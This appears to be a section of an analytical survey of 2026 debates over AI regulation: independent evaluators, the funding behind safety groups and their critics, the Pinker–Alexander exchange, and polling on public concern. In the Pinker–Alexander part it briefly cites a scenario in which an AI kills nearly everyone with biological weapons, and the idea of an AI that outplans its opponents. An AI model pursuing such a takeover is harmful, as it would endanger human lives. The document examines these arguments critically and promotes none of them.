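In his article of 17 September, Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, and believes that Amodei means it. But he distrusts Amodei's interests, observing that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf's main objection is to letting the industry police itself. He replies that banks admit the supervisors Amodei takes as his model because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 would eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's own investors paid evaluators enough to stay, the evaluators would no longer be independent. He thinks the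 arrangement would resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor Arthur Andersen.

Anthropic's power to veto METR's October review supports much of Karpf's criticism. But he goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had already proposed letting the government block unsafe models, and his November outline would put embedded evaluators into law. That answers Karpf's point about legal force but not his point about pay. A public levy on AI companies could fund the evaluators' salaries, and a waiting period would slow their movement into jobs at companies they had inspected.

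Karpf also wants governments to use powers they already have. He cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future similarly distrusts the companies and demands strict regulation.

### The September backlash

Coxon's resignation thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*. Within days of the thread, critics attacked the people and organisations warning about AI. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, wrote on 17 September that allies of Anthropic backed the groups issuing the warnings. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared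 safety experts to the researchers who had advised social media companies on disinformation. It complained that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR worked with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government, but neither complaint is evidence that METR misjudged a model.

Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of critical accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. Each became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that the industry funds. Others had no known ties, and a few belonged to left-wing writers who regard safety fears as industry hype.

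Johnston's evidence that industry figures amplified the backlash is good. His evidence for central coordination is weaker, because people who independently disliked the same viral thread would also have posted at the same time. He searched for critics and did not count safety advocates' posts in the same way, so his figures cannot be used to compare how much each side organised. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI.

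Both sides received money. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that by mid-October safety groups, too, were spending heavily on elections. Several of the funding links became public only after the September argument.

| Group | Side | Reported money or ties | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against most AI rules | More than $100 million at launch from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Hashim and Irwin |
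| Build American AI | Against most AI rules | $5,000 for each optimistic post by an online creator | Huxiu |
| Public First | For safety rules | Backing from Anthropic; a further $3 million to a group supporting the candidate Scott Wiener | Hashim and Irwin |
| Tomorrow Together | For safety rules | $4 million in campaign spending | Hashim and Irwin |
| Future of Life Institute | For safety rules | $8 million for advertisements in key states | Huxiu |

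In November, Hashim (2026) added in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against AI "red tape", are executives at the firm Sacks founded. On the safety side, Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the charity Coefficient Giving. Much of the charity's future funding depends on two AI companies going public.

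Bass was right that AI companies' success feeds parts of the safety movement, and Johnston that companies with an interest in fewer rules fund some of the movement's loudest critics. Paid messages also make it harder to judge how many people independently hold a view. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a video on 5 September that a lobbying agency had offered to pay her to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the agency had already written the script and would not name its client. Hossenfelder refused, and said others were paying for optimistic messages.

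### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted that AI will cause human extinction. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander publicly challenged him to a debate, accusing him of calling people worried about AI paranoid and of spreading claims that they feared it only because they were male or led unconventional lives. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that he had never criticised Alexander and was attacking ideas, not people. The two accounts are compatible, because Alexander complained partly about other people's insults that Pinker had passed on, while Pinker defended what he had written himself.

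They also disagreed about what the argument for danger assumes. Pinker thought it treated intelligence as a single quantity that grows until an AI knows everything. He answered that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. On 6 October, Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his own argument assumed much less. It required that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will at some point surpass people. He pointed out that models which translate well also tend to write and forecast well, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

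Alexander in turn read Pinker as repeatedly denying that AI would improve. He quoted Pinker's remark from 2023, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and noted that an OpenAI model had since solved Navier–Stokes. Pinker underestimated the progress, but his point about experiments doesn't depend on that forecast, because even with a brilliant model, researchers would still have to wait to see whether a drug works in patients. Alexander's argument doesn't require an omniscient AI, since one with ordinary knowledge could be dangerous if it planned much better than its opponents.

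On 23 November, Pinker (2026) opened his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with a scene from "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and that the scenario's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. The killing in the scene happens in mid-2030, in one of two endings, so the scene doesn't show that Alexander expected to die within months. Forecasters can also call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a 20 per cent chance, if they give every other year less. Alexander's own odds imply that he thinks humanity will probably survive.

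In Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Rand tells both men that they agree AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban. That is nearly right. Pinker's first letter was subtitled "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive". But Alexander, as Mowshowitz points out, still supports a global pause, which would forbid training new models while it lasted.

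### What the targets propose

The label "decel" fits many of the cautious, but far fewer want to stop AI, though nobody has counted how many do. The Future of Life Institute's signatories want to prohibit superintelligence, and in October 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on it too. But the employees behind the July statement asked only for the means to slow down. About a third of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 preferred slower progress, but few wanted it much slower.

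Few prominent accelerationists say they oppose all rules. Sacks accepts targeted ones. In *Failing the Future*, an essay from spring 2026, Leicht notes that OpenAI's Industrial Policy Blueprint proposes minimal guardrails, along with payments to the public and shorter working weeks. Leicht wants accelerationism to survive in a more moderate form, yet he suspects that such plans may be "unachievable by design". The movement had long asked mainly for a ban on state AI laws with no federal law to replace them. A fair test is whether accelerationists spend money to pass their own proposals, and by October Leading the Future had spent most of its money on other things.

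Most supporters of open weights would not publish every model. The July letter's signatories accept that publication carries risks, and Z.AI's framework would withhold the most dangerous models. Gold comes closest to the caricature of a supporter who would publish everything, but even his proposed law exempts research models.

### What the public thinks

All sides claim the public's support. Hashim and Irwin write that voters "overwhelmingly want AI regulation", while officials who attack effective altruism describe fear of AI as the belief of an unrepresentative clique. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, reported by Our World in Data, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten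 human survival. A Politico poll that Forlini cites found 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

These results show that worry about AI extends beyond left-wing activists. They are less useful for choosing a policy. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a federal testing agency, and "somewhat concerned" can mean anything from mild unease to real fear. Advertising and months of news about rogue agents may also have influenced the answers. Accelerationists can argue that the public is mistaken, but they can't easily claim that it shares their view on pace. None of the three results concerns open weights, so they support neither side of that debate.
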